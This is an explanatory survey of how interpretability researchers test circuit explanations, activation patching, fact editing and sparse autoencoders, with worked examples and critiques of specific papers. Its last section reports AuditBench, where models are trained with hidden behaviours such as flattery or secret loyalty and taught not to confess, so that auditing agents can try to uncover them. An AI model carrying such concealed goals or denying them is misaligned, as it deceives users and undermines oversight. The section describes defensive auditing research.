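Researchers must also decide whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node changes what a component sends to every later component, while ablating an edge changes only what that component sends to one of them. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of choices.

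They then tested the indirect-object circuit again. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. With mean ablation of edges at the token positions specified in the circuit, the median was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name by a larger margin than the whole model did. This is worrying because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically clear only for nodes. Ablating at all token positions also lowered the score.

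The circuit's score also depended on the prompts. When John was the subject, the circuit scored higher on sentences that begin "When John and Mary" than on those that begin "When Mary and John". Scores also rose when Miller and colleagues averaged over more sentences for mean ablation.

The score even depended on whether the percentage was calculated before or after averaging across prompts. Suppose that the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 for the circuit and 2.25 for the model, a score of 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher scores.

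The percentages for single prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands. Such values can arise when the model's own logit difference is close to zero, so they may be weak evidence about the circuit. But the spread was large even in the middle half of the prompts. A circuit that is right on average may therefore poorly describe how the model handles a particular sentence.

Some of these disagreements are about what the circuit should explain. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer that had been compiled from a known program instead of trained. It outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the edge can be left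 out. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had appeared to make mistakes on this model because researchers had compared their results with the zero-ablation circuit. All three were perfect when measured against the resample-ablation circuit.

Researchers should therefore use zero ablation to study how GPT-2 comes to output a name at all, and mean ablation to study how it selects the name. But the choice of research question doesn't justify every difference between tests, since no question about GPT-2 depends on how many sentences are averaged for mean ablation.

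Scores can also be much further from 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studied circuits for sentences whose grammar is temporarily ambiguous. One circuit scored 3.48, where 1 would match the model, probably because it lacked many features that counteract those it included. Another scored 0.07 and would need many more features to capture the full mechanism.

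### Causal scrubbing

None of these scores depends on the descriptions of the heads, so a circuit with the right 26 heads and the wrong descriptions would get the same score. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* presents a stricter test that takes the descriptions into account.

Researchers write their explanation as a small program and match each step to a component of the model. They then replace a component's activation with one from a random input on which the matching step has the same value as on the current input. If the explanation is right, the swap should make no difference. Components that supposedly don't matter can receive activations from any input. The researchers repeat this at every step back to the input, making all the swaps together, and measure how much of the model's performance remains.

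In the indirect-object circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads carry information about both whether the repeated name came first or second and the name itself. If they carried only the order, replacing their outputs with those from a sentence that has different names in the same order should leave the logit difference about the same. When Wang and colleagues made this swap, it fell from 3.55 to 2.45, so an explanation based on order alone is incomplete. Order still matters more than the name, since the logit difference fell to −0.99 when the team reversed the order signal and kept the name signal. Full causal scrubbing would also replace the inputs to these heads and to every other part of the explanation.

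Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. An explanation with three claims recovered 72% of the model's performance. Leaving out one of the two more detailed claims raised this to 84% or 88%, depending on which was dropped. More specific explanations permit more swaps, so they have more chances to fail. In a two-layer language model, the team tested an explanation of induction heads, which help to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. A simple version recovered 35%, and adding several missing pathways raised this to 86%.

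Passing this test still doesn't prove that an explanation is right. If two properties always occur together in the data, researchers can mistake a detector of one for a detector of the other and get the same score. An explanation can also score too well if it ignores components that work against the behaviour, such as the negative name movers.

Low scores are also hard to interpret. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the post, said a few months later, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." In a later review, he called the results for the indirect-object circuit "mediocre". He concluded that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and that researchers seldom use causal scrubbing partly because it makes their explanations look bad. One early commenter had worried that the test is too strict. Whether it is too strict depends on the purpose of the explanation, but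 a circuit that fails causal scrubbing can't support detailed claims about what each part computes.

### Can a patch create what it seems to find?

Attention heads can carry several kinds of information at once, so researchers often patch a single direction in activation space instead of a whole component. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction that, when patched, changes the model's answer in the intended way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a patch can succeed by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

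Their toy network turns a number x into three hidden activations, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. Since h₂ is always zero, the output is just h₃, which equals x. The output would change if h₂ were nonzero. The first activation, h₁, varies with the input but can't affect the output.

We now patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which does not involve h₃. The hidden activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and their dot products with v are 5/√2 and 1/√2. The patch adds the difference times v, which is (2, 2, 0), to the second vector. This gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input were 5, although the patch did not change h₃, which normally carries this information. Instead, the difference in h₁ between the two inputs caused the patch to raise h₂ from 0 to 2.

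Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction encoding the order of the names in one MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found unimportant. Patching the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, but patching the entire layer increased it by 8%. When the team removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

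Patching a direction in the residual stream worked much better. It reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and still by 127.5% after the team likewise removed the part that cannot affect later components. So the method can find a direction that the model uses, but a successful patch does not show that the model uses the patched direction.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They see such directions as facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that the check for illusions would reject good explanations. In the toy network, for example, h₃ obviously carries the input, but removing the part of its direction that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this gives 1.8 instead of 5.

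That result depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. Makelov and colleagues define patching with directions of length 1, and if we rescale this one to that length, the output is 5 again. But the same is true of the misleading direction v, so the check doesn't distinguish the two in this network. They acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the axes of the hidden layer can swap the directions' roles. They argue that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

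The two teams also disagree about how to measure success. The MLP patch made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues reply that a consistent shift of about half the logit difference matters, since three such components together would change the answer. Wu and colleagues' own experiments gave similar figures for the MLP layer and the residual stream, so the dispute is about how to interpret them. Both sets of results are a reason to patch the whole component as well, because if patching one direction has a far larger effect, that direction may not carry information the model normally uses.

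### Locating a fact and editing it

The same difficulty affects *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which used causal tracing on 1,000 facts, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original residual stream at the subject's last token, in layer 15 of GPT-2 XL, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

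These results suggested that MLP layers in the middle of the model look up facts about the subject. The team tested the idea with an editing method called ROME, which treats an MLP layer's output matrix W as a store of keys and values. The key k is a vector for the subject, and the value v is a vector that makes the model give the new answer. ROME changes the matrix to

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where C describes how keys vary in ordinary text, which helps to limit damage to other facts, and Λ is a vector chosen so that Ŵk = v. On one benchmark, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 99.6%, so this result did little to set ROME apart. The stronger case for it came from a harder test with false statements, where ROME's edits carried over to new wordings and left unrelated facts alone, while other methods did worse on one or the other.

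If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of them outside the layers that researchers usually edit. At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

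ROME worked so well at almost every layer that there was little variation in its success for causal tracing to predict. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. This also supports the main conclusion, because if editing works at nearly every layer, a successful edit in one layer can't confirm that the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues also found little relation between tracing results and the success of other editing methods. When they designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing more closely, tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer still predicted success much better.

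Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact. That would explain why edits work in several middle layers, but not why they work equally well when tracing points to early or late layers. Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation by showing that a ROME-style edit has roughly the same effect as patching one direction in an MLP layer, so it could also work by activating an otherwise unused pathway. Their experiments on facts are weaker evidence than their mathematics, because they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only make the model return one memorised answer.

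Causal tracing shows that certain MLP activations can restore a model's answer after noise has damaged the input, and ROME shows that changing an MLP layer is enough to change the answer. Neither result shows that the layer identified by tracing is the best one to edit.

### Circuit studies since 2025

Newer circuit studies often use components smaller than attention heads, such as neurons (Arora and colleagues) or weight subcomponents (Vigouroux and Sharkey). Smaller components allow more precise edits, but a method that looks for a small set of components can still miss a redundant one.

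*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which studies failures on the indirect-object task, reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of the paper's prompts right. The original study reported 99.3%, but it counted only how often the model preferred the right name to the wrong one. In that study, the right name's average probability was 49%, so other words must often have competed with both names. A circuit that reproduces the average preference between two names may not explain why the model gets a particular prompt wrong.

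There is still no standard test for circuits. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, propose a common framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms and list evaluation among the field's open problems. AI agents that look for circuits add another difficulty, because they may have memorized the published answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5 described the indirect-object circuit in detail, including the name movers and S-inhibition heads, but attributed the discovery to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. An agent that appears to rediscover this circuit may therefore only be recalling it.

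## Can one network have several equally good explanations?

When one circuit passes its tests, other circuits may pass them too. Interpretability researchers describe this problem with a term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can single out one set of values for its parameters. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out every other explanation that meets the same standards.

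The number of equally good explanations depends on the experiments used to compare them. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at or weighing the filings won't reveal which one is magnetised, but a magnet will.

### Two recipes for XOR

XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is "a or b, but not both". Another is "a without b, or b without a". Both methods always give the same output, so only the intermediate results could show which one a network uses.

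Patching those intermediate results does not always settle the matter. Consider a small network that works in two steps:

u = 2a − b,  v = ReLU(a + b − 1)

r = ReLU(u − 2v),  s = ReLU(−u − 2v)

It outputs 1 if r + s is above zero, and 0 otherwise.

| a, b | u | v | r | s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

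In the upper line, u is nonzero whenever a or b is 1, and v is 1 only when both are. This matches "a or b, but not both". In the lower line, r is positive only when a is 1 and b is 0, and s is positive only when b is 1 and a is 0. This matches the other recipe.

Suppose we run the network on (1, 1) but copy in the value of v from a run on (1, 0), which is 0. "Both" is now false while "a or b" is still true, so the "not both" recipe predicts an output of 1. The network does output 1, because r rises to 1. If we instead run it on (1, 0) and copy in r from a run on (0, 0), neither "a without b" nor "b without a" holds, so the other recipe predicts 0, and the network outputs 0. Every other patch of u and v, or of r and s, also gives the output that the matching recipe predicts, so both explanations get a perfect score.

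### How many explanations pass?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted the competing explanations of trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

The researchers tested every possible circuit in the network and kept those that still gave the right answer on all the test data with the rest of the network removed. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". A reading passed if applying the gate to the neuron's inputs always gave the value indicated by the neuron's own activation. In total, 85 circuits passed the first test, with an average of about 536 readings each, which makes 45,543 explanations of the same network.

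They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that match its intermediate results. They measured the match by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patches after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. They tried two algorithms, which both reached an IIA of 100% and matched the network in a total of 159 different ways.

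Some of these explanations differ very little. The team did not require circuits to be minimal, so adding a harmless neuron to a circuit produces another circuit. In a second XOR network, they listed all 24 readings of one circuit, and several differ only in how a neuron would respond to input combinations that never occur. Other differences matter more. One neuron in that circuit is most active when exactly one input is 1, least active when both are, and in between when neither is. It computes either "exactly one" or "not both", depending on where a researcher draws the line between "off" and "on".

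For the second network, the tests ruled out all but four of 56 formulas for XOR. Those four matched the network perfectly, and all were versions of "a or b, but not both".

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches to an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates. Language models also have to do many things with the same components, so they may have fewer rival explanations than their size suggests. However, the team found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones.

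Nobody can search a whole language model exhaustively, and studies of parts of these models disagree. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters that had different components but were functionally interchangeable. The circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not interchangeable, which makes it easier to identify a single explanation, since researchers can use further tests to choose between circuits that behave differently. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons, so the number of alternatives also depends on the ablation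 method.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory of what it means for a simple algorithm to describe a complicated network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses it as a common framework for activation patching, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and several other methods.

The theory requires a map, τ, that translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. For the "not both" recipe, τ translates a nonzero u as "a or b is true" and v = 1 as "both are true". Each intervention i on the network also needs a matching intervention ω(i) on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for all these interventions,

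τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

In other words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as making the matching change in the algorithm.

In the simplest case, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons, but this is rare in trained networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that sees two pairs of objects and determines whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not match this algorithm to groups of neurons, but they could match it to the network after rotating the axes of a hidden layer.

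Researchers therefore often put an alignment map, φ, between the network and the algorithm. They apply φ to a layer's activations, patch part of the result, and use the inverse of φ to turn it back into activations. Distributed alignment search, the method that Makelov and colleagues criticised, learns a rotation as φ. The definition of causal abstraction also allows more complex maps.

### When any map will do

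Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on φ, causal abstraction excludes almost nothing. Their theorem has five premises:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
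- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task.

If these assumptions hold, every algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network, at least for patches that copy values from other runs. This is because the map φ can carry out the algorithm itself, roughly as a huge lookup table would. The activations identify the input, so φ can compute any of the algorithm's variables from them. Each output can be reached from some activation, so the inverse of φ can turn any patched combination of values into an activation that produces the answer the algorithm requires.

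The premises are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the premise about distinguishing inputs almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if rounding is ignored. The premise about outputs can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every token in practice.

The team then trained non-linear maps on real networks to test whether the maps they had proved to exist could be found in practice. They used the indirect-object task and an algorithm with a single intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person introduced. In Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task, the maps reached an IIA of 100%. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but its most complex map had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly in line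 with the model's performance on the task.

On the task with two pairs of objects, the maps failed for an algorithm that copies the first object and works out everything else in a single step. Its IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, no better than guessing on a balanced yes-or-no task. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear maps were too small for this algorithm.

The argument resembles an older one by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that if any mapping between physical states and computational states is allowed, ordinary objects implement all sorts of computations. Other philosophers replied that the mapping must also respect causes and effects. Causal abstraction meets this requirement but still has the same problem.

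### What justifies a limit on the map?

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. One reason is that later parts of a network can easily use information that a linear function can read. Geiger and colleagues list linear maps that have worked for arithmetic, factual recall and sentiment, and know of no variable in a pretrained language model that requires a non-linear map. But researchers were looking for linear structure in this work, so they might well have missed anything else. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence store information non-linearly, using the direction of a vector for the symbol and the vector's length for the position.

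Sutter and colleagues intuitively favor linear maps because the maps' scores follow the model's performance, but they admit that they have no formal argument for this preference. Even linear maps sometimes had an IIA above the model's accuracy, which suggests that they too can add something the model lacks. The researchers recommend choosing the kind of map case by case.

A limit could also come from the structure of the explanation. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, consider explanations that give each concept its own block of coordinates. They prove that no such explanation breaks if one changes the coordinates within a block in any reversible way, shuffles coordinates while keeping track of which block each belongs to, or does both, but that every other reversible change breaks at least one.

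For example, take two binary coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and replace x₁ with y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying the value of x₂ into y₁ instead of writing a fixed value, so an intervention on one concept depends on the value of another.

This is a principled reason to forbid maps that mix blocks, but the resulting rule differs from requiring maps to be linear. It permits non-linear changes within a block, while a rotation that mixes neurons, although linear, can break explanations based on single neurons. Researchers also have to choose the blocks first, and the theorem does not determine which choice is right.

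Geiger and colleagues propose judging an explanation by how well it predicts what happens with new inputs. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense even when the map between the two is very contrived, but deny that every such algorithm explains the network well. For example, if a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by the obvious algorithm, the same algorithm should also work for pairs of arrows. Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind. When the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences, their non-linear map had low IIA.

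Of these limits, prediction on new inputs is the best justified, because it does not assume that the network stores information in a particular way. It still depends on how different the new inputs are. The same maps had done well on unseen sentences with familiar names, so a researcher who tested only those sentences would have accepted them.

### When are two explanations the same?

To count competing explanations, we also need a rule for when two explanations are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this rule, the two recipes for XOR are different, even though one network can implement them both. A network with only the hidden neurons ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a) computes "a without b, or b without a". Its hidden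 activations are the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so they cannot represent "both", which the other recipe requires.

Sun and Toneva use this idea to test whether two models share an interpretation, without first working out what it is. They make a variant of one model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then check which of the two original models has activations more like the variant's, judged by how well linear functions convert one set into the other. If the models share an interpretation, each should win about half the time. The team does this in both directions for n rounds and counts the number of times, s, that a variant is closer to its own original. The score, called congruity, is

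1 − |s/n − 1|

The congruity is 0 if the variant is always closer to its own original (s = 2n) and 1 if it is closer half the time (s = n).

They first tried this on a task where they knew the answers: deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that count, and produced 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflects how similar two algorithms are.

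On the indirect-object task, earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B were rated equivalent, which suggests that researchers could sometimes explain a small model and apply the explanation to one many times larger. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and the team isn't sure why.

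The method relies on some of the choices it might help to settle. For example, if the circuit omits a backup head, changing that head could alter the interpretation that the variant is supposed to preserve. The method compares activations linearly, and Sun and Toneva agree that equivalence depends on the level of detail and the maps researchers allow. Congruity also can't show which explanation of a model is right, because two models could share several explanations.

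### One true explanation or several useful ones?

Some researchers assume that a network has one true explanation and that better evidence will find it. The XOR network partly supports this view. Copying u from a run on (0, 1) into a run on (1, 0) leaves the output at 1, as the "not both" recipe predicts. But it also switches r off and s on, which the recipe doesn't cover. A researcher who recorded r and s would discover that the sign of u shows which input was 1. An account that includes the sign covers both steps of the network, whereas the two recipes describe the network only partially.

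More evidence will not always narrow several explanations down to one. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make identical predictions. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected because it uses one more neuron than another.

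The alternative is to accept several explanations if they are equally good for prediction and control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also takes this view. Both XOR recipes pass this test, and they are useful for different edits. Fixing v at 0 makes the network compute "a or b", and fixing s at 0 makes it compute "a without b". Some other disagreements are probably just as harmless, such as when sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds learn different features that describe the same plane.

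However, two explanations can predict equally well on one set of inputs and differ on another, as the experiment with new names shows. Researchers can therefore reasonably accept several explanations for a particular purpose if they have tested them on the inputs and interventions that purpose involves. Accepting several is harder to defend when the goal is a complete explanation, which has to be right about all of the model's behaviour.

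Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. Both XOR recipes would fail this standard, while the account that includes the sign of u would meet it. That account is longer than either recipe, and in a large model the standard could make an explanation that is already hard to read much longer.

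## How do researchers check the methods themselves?

An unreliable method can produce a convincing explanation, and many people who use these methods cannot tell when an explanation is unreliable. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience explaining AI models. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had either not checked whether their explanations were faithful or assumed that they were.

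Researchers can test a method by applying it where they already know the answer. The simplest case is a network that has learned nothing.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 50 false alarms.

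*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar experiment on BERT with random weights. Some of the network's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, at the usual 5% threshold. A standard correction for the number of tests would remove most such results. But a probe trained on the activations also predicted this better than chance, and the correction does not address that result. A random network scrambles its input but preserves some of the information in it, so a probe can still pick up traces of words like "wonderful" and "awful".

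The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with random copies of itself. Suppose that a method scores T on the trained network. Researchers make B copies with new random weights, apply the same method to each, and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least T) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random copies rarely do as well. With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

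This test, run with 100 random copies of BERT, greatly changed the conclusions. Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test couldn't distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, the researchers tried to predict places' latitude and longitude from their names. The vectors the model looks up for each token already explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to 38%. Trained layers did slightly better than random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the model.

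The failed tests mean that the probe's success is not evidence that training put information about sentiment into BERT's activations, though the activations may still contain it. To isolate what the layers add, researchers can instead keep the trained token vectors and randomise only the layers, as in the experiment on places.

The paper treats an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. Researchers should say which questions the explanation is meant to answer, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured errors. They should then report the uncertainty and test the explanation against alternatives. One objection is that the failures are specific to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. The paper argues that many of the fixes so far, such as limiting how powerful a probe can be, are statistical remedies that researchers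 introduced one at a time. It exempts exploratory work from these requirements because such work is meant to generate hypotheses, not test them.

### Why random networks have readable features

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the same check to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge whether marked tokens activated the feature.

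In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for random models as for trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models than in the larger ones. The test can still produce low scores. When the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of token vectors, so that a word no longer had a consistent vector, the scores fell to roughly chance.

A little algebra suggests why random networks do so well. Suppose that the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

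Wx = (WD)z

This is still a sum of a few directions with the same strengths, although the directions themselves have changed. An SAE can therefore find structure that was already in the text. Real layers are also non-linear, but Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random non-linear layers can preserve this structure too, and may even make it sparser.

The main objection is that the score favors the wrong features. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter points out that features active on a single token are the easiest to describe, and that SAEs on random networks still have plenty of them. Anthropic ran a similar control on a one-layer model in 2023. The random version had features for single tokens such as "span" and "nature", but the researchers could make little sense of the others.

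Heap and colleagues' own data support this objection. They measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but not in later layers of random models. The researchers claim only that a high average score can't show that SAEs have learned something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them. This is a serious problem for anyone comparing SAEs by average score, but a smaller one for someone who has studied a particular abstract feature in detail.

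The result also holds outside language. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD* (2026) studies a network that processes the output of particle collisions. Standard SAE scores did not distinguish the trained network from an untrained one. Nor did they distinguish the trained network's activations from a copy in which the researchers had shuffled each of the 128 activations independently across tokens. Shuffling keeps each activation's values but destroys the combinations that an SAE is supposed to find.

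Some newer measures do distinguish trained models from random copies. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features directly in a model's activations, without training an SAE. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, its method scored 0.80 on Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.61 on a random copy. The scores for Mistral 7B were 0.84 and 0.68. Of 175 features, none reached the threshold of 0.75 in the random copies of Qwen and Gemma, and 11 did in the random copy of Mistral. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) measures a geometric property of an SAE's dictionary, and this measure separated a trained model from its random copy at all ten layers tested. Both studies used only one random copy of each model. By the formula above, one copy can't give a p-value below 0.5, so both results need to be repeated with more copies.

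A method can reject random controls and still often be wrong. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested features of Pythia models that were active mainly before one particular next token. The criterion for accepting a feature rejected all 16 artificial ones, including random directions. The researchers then ablated the 150 features that best fitted the criterion in each of four layers. If a feature contributes to predicting "the", removing it should harm predictions of "the" more than other predictions. This happened for 45% of the features they could evaluate, compared with 0.5% of control features that were active about as often. The criterion is therefore informative, but more than half of the evaluated features that met it failed the ablation test. Some of these may still contribute to predicting their token, because other components can compensate for an ablated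 feature.

### Networks with a known mechanism

Testing a method on a random network can reveal false discoveries, but a method that never reported anything would also pass that test. To find out whether a method misses things, researchers need to test it on networks that contain something they already know is there.

One approach is to write a program and compile it into the weights of a transformer. Google DeepMind released such a compiler, Tracr, in 2023, and the small transformer that Miller and colleagues used to test circuit-finding methods was compiled. Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. The compiler gives each variable its own place in the residual stream and doesn't create backup heads unless the programmer asks for them. A method that fails on a compiled network has a serious problem, but success is little evidence that it will work on a trained network such as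 GPT-2. InterpBench, released in 2024, is a collection of transformers trained to follow known circuits, which gives them more realistic weights than compiled networks have.

Researchers can also generate activations from features they have chosen, without using a network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them to make each activation. They configured four types of SAE with the number of features and the number to use at a time, neither of which anyone knows for a real model.

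When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was solvable. A BatchTopK SAE, which lets the number of active features vary between tokens, recovered 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about two-thirds of the variance. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. They found almost only the most common ones.

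A good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee the right features. It is harder to say how often SAEs fail this badly on language models. The artificial space is very crowded. With 19 other features active at full strength, the typical interference with a reading would be about 0.44, compared with 0.16 in the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and 100 other features. The artificial features were also independent, whereas real ones often occur together, which Korznikov and colleagues expect to make the task even harder.

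### Models with a planted behaviour

Researchers can train a behaviour into a large model and see whether an auditor finds it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which produced 56 models.

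The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one extra tool, and it had ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Another model judged whether any guess was right. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing prompts | 58.0% |
| Predicting the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
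| Supplying the start of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only text. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models taught with conversations. SAEs and the logit lens were of little use on any type of model.

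These results depend on the agent as well as the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence, but the agent ignored it, lost it among irrelevant results or failed to turn it into a guess. A better agent might learn more from the same SAE. The SAE tool also examined only 50 general prompts, so it could have missed behaviours that appear in specific situations.

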